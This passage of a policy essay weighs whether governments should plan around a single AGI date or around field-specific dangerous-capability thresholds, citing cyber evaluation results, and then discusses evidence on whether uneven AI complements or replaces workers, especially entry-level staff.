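A date for AGI is much easier to plan around than a set of thresholds, because ministries can share one deadline and a legislature can fund a programme to meet it. Tracking each field separately requires specialists, secret test materials and constant renewal. Even at a well-funded institute, five months' work on Zero Energy was overtaken the first time it was used. Many governments couldn't afford to do this for even one field.

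General progress also gives some warning of dangerous spikes. Morris and colleagues expect a rising floor to make them more likely, because complex attacks combine reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge. The Zero Energy result fits this argument, since the Astra models are general-purpose systems and AISI thought their success might reflect greater autonomous problem-solving than in earlier models. But the same general progress produced no comparable jump in SecureBio's biology tests. Officials can use a broad measure to decide when to look more closely, but they still need separate tests to find out which capabilities are dangerous.

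Those tests cover only the fields that somebody chose. OpenAI's card includes ratings for three fields but not for persuasion, which Sarma and colleagues list among the dangerous capabilities that may precede AGI. A government that relied entirely on such ratings could miss a spike in a field without a threshold. Morris and colleagues warned in January 2026 that an unexpected spike in automated vulnerability detection could compromise power grids or banks before their defences matured. The spring models surprised even the institute that was already measuring cyber capabilities.

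The two approaches work reasonably well together. A government can use a general measure to decide how often to test and how widely to search for new dangers, and field-specific thresholds to decide which safeguards to introduce. It needs a forecast of when AGI will arrive mainly for plans that depend on nearly all human work becoming automatable.

### Helping workers or replacing them

The shape of progress might affect how suddenly employment changes, as well as when. Morris and colleagues hypothesize that AI systems with uneven abilities will mostly complement workers, while systems with more even abilities will replace them abruptly. An employment ministry would want time to retrain people in the first case and emergency income support in the second.

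The evidence from 2026 partly fits the first case. In an August update of their research on AI and jobs, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found no widespread displacement of workers, as one would expect if uneven AI still needed people to make up for its weaknesses. But they also found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. If AI caused that difference, uneven systems can already replace some workers, or at least lead employers to hire fewer of them.

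The hypothesis may still be right about experienced workers. Junior staff often do the well-defined parts of a job, which suit current AI, while senior colleagues handle exceptions and rely on unwritten knowledge. The same system could then complement a senior employee and remove the need to hire a junior one. Morris and colleagues themselves allow that AI may replace workers in some sectors before AGI.

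The lack of widespread displacement can't confirm their hypothesis, because they also expect systems with even capabilities to have little effect at first. A stronger test would measure how uneven AI's performance is across the tasks in each occupation, then check whether employment holds up better where the unevenness is greater. Until somebody does this, entry-level hiring in exposed occupations is probably a better early indicator for an employment ministry than total unemployment, which could stay low while young people find it harder to start a career.
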